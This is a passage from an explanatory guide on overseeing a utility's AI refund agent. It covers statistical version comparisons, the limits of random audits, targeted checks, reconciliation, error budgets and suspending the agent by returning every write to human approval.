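| Customer mix | Customers with two accounts rise from 5% to 10% of refunds | A new calculation with the current shares, and more tests of the growing group |

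A change in a safeguard also matters, because it can alter the limit on wrong refunds.

Since a provider may change a hosted model without notice, the utility should ask for a fixed version and record which version handled each request. It can also run the same 200 test requests every night and compare the resulting writes. A sudden increase in differences would suggest that something has changed, even if the utility changed nothing itself.

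### How many runs a comparison takes

After a change, the utility wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. If p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the lower rate it wants to be able to detect, the number of runs is:

**Runs per version = 6.18 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 6.18 reflects the choice to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and to require an 80% chance of detecting the fall if the new one really has dropped to p₂ (80% power). Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes 6.18 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,800 runs of each version. A team that compares only 100 runs of each could easily miss this doubling of the error rate.

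This comparison is impractical for rare errors. Detecting a rise in the rate of wrong refunds from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 185,000 runs per version, which is more than three years of refunds.

Testing both versions on the same requests takes fewer requests than testing them on separate sets, because only the requests they handle differently affect the comparison. If the new version fails 1% of requests that the old one handled correctly, and fixes none of the old one's failures, about 670 requests are enough to detect the change. More are needed if it also fixes some failures or if either version's results vary from run to run. Staff can also read the cases where the two versions' writes differ, which often reveals the cause faster than comparing success rates does.

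The utility can therefore rerun all the stored acceptance requests after every change. For refunds, this may cost as little as $900. If the new version makes the same correct writes as the old one on every request, it has passed the same test, provided nobody used those requests to tune it.

A new version that passes should still start with a small share of live work. Suppose it has a fault that makes 1% of its refunds wrong. If the version handles 5% of refunds for the first month, it will issue about two wrong refunds instead of 42.

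### What a random audit can miss

Many organisations check a small random sample of the agent's writes once they stop reviewing each one. The table shows what a 2% audit would find in a year if the auditors noticed every harmful write in the sample.

| Writes | Checked per year | Errors found at the limit | Errors found if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case notes | 14,000 | 140 | 280 |
| Contact-detail changes | 4,980 | 5 | 10 |
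| Refunds | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The audit works well for case notes and has a fair chance of revealing a doubling in the rate of harmful changes to contact details, but it is almost useless for refunds. If the rate of harmful refunds were at the limit, the auditors would find one every ten years on average, or one every five years if the rate doubled. Even if the rate rose tenfold, they would have a 37% chance of finding none in the first year. A manager who saw a clean audit each year might conclude that the agent was safe, even though the audit was unlikely to detect a problem.

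The last phase of the Utah contract has the same limitation. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a 5% sample would include a dangerous renewal about every 20 months.

### Better signals than a random sample

The utility can find more errors with the same effort by checking the refunds most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the agent got 0.1% of refunds wrong for customers with two accounts at one address. Checking 1,000 of those refunds a year would find one error on average, ten times as many as a random sample of the same size. The utility could also check unusually large refunds and those where a tool failed and the agent tried again. It should still check a small random sample, because targeted checks find only the kinds of error that somebody already suspects.

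Complaints cover every customer at no extra cost. If three of the five customers affected by harmful refunds complained, the utility would learn of three errors instead of an average of 0.1. But customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and those who never expected a refund may not know that one is missing. Staff should link each complaint to the agent's log so that they can notice when several have the same cause. The Utah contract requires Doctronic to tell users how to complain to the state and to report complaints and any harm it learns of, but a patient who feels ill may not suspect that the renewed prescription is the cause.

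Reconciliation means comparing two separately kept records of the same events. Every night, a program can match each refund in the payment service's ledger with a corrected bill in the utility's records. This covers all 50,000 refunds and finds duplicates, missing payments and wrong amounts within a day. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, both records may show the same wrong account, so the program also has to compare the refunded account with the one the customer logged in to when making the request. The next meter reading is a slower check, because a bad correction will make the following month's consumption look odd.

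If the utility also counts wrong refunds that a safeguard blocked or reversed, it will have about 50 cases a year instead of five, and a doubling of the rate would probably show up within three months.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of harm the agent may do in a given period before the utility suspends it. For refunds, the annual cap of five can serve as the budget. The utility should count harmful refunds over the past twelve months rather than the calendar year. Otherwise, an agent that made five in December would start again from zero in January.

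If the utility finds every harmful refund, an agent exactly at the limit will use up this budget in about 56% of years, an agent at half the limit in 11%, and one at twice the limit in 97%. The rule therefore sometimes suspends an acceptable agent, but this seems a reasonable tradeoff because it also stops nearly every agent at twice the limit.

An error counts against the budget only if somebody finds it. If the 2% audit were the only way to find errors, an agent with an error rate twice the limit would take about 25 years to use up a budget of five errors. The utility should therefore have reconciliation in place before it relies on a budget.

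The annual count also reacts too slowly to a sudden fault. A second rule could suspend the agent after two harmful refunds in one week, which would happen only about once every four years if the agent made harmful refunds at the highest allowed rate. The allowed rate for wrongful disconnections is 0.01 a year, or one per century, so the first one should suspend the agent from that task immediately.

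Each tier needs its own budget, because under a single weighted total like Bajaj's, a month with few errors in case notes would allow more harmful refunds.

The utility can suspend the agent without switching it off by returning it to the stage where a person approves every write, as in Utah's newer pilots. Approving 137 refunds a day takes about ten hours of staff time, so the utility has to keep enough trained clerks to do it. If it has let them all go, managers will be under pressure to end the suspension before anyone has found the fault. The manager who accepted the original limit should decide when to end it, after developers have reproduced the error, corrected its cause and added the case to the permanent tests.
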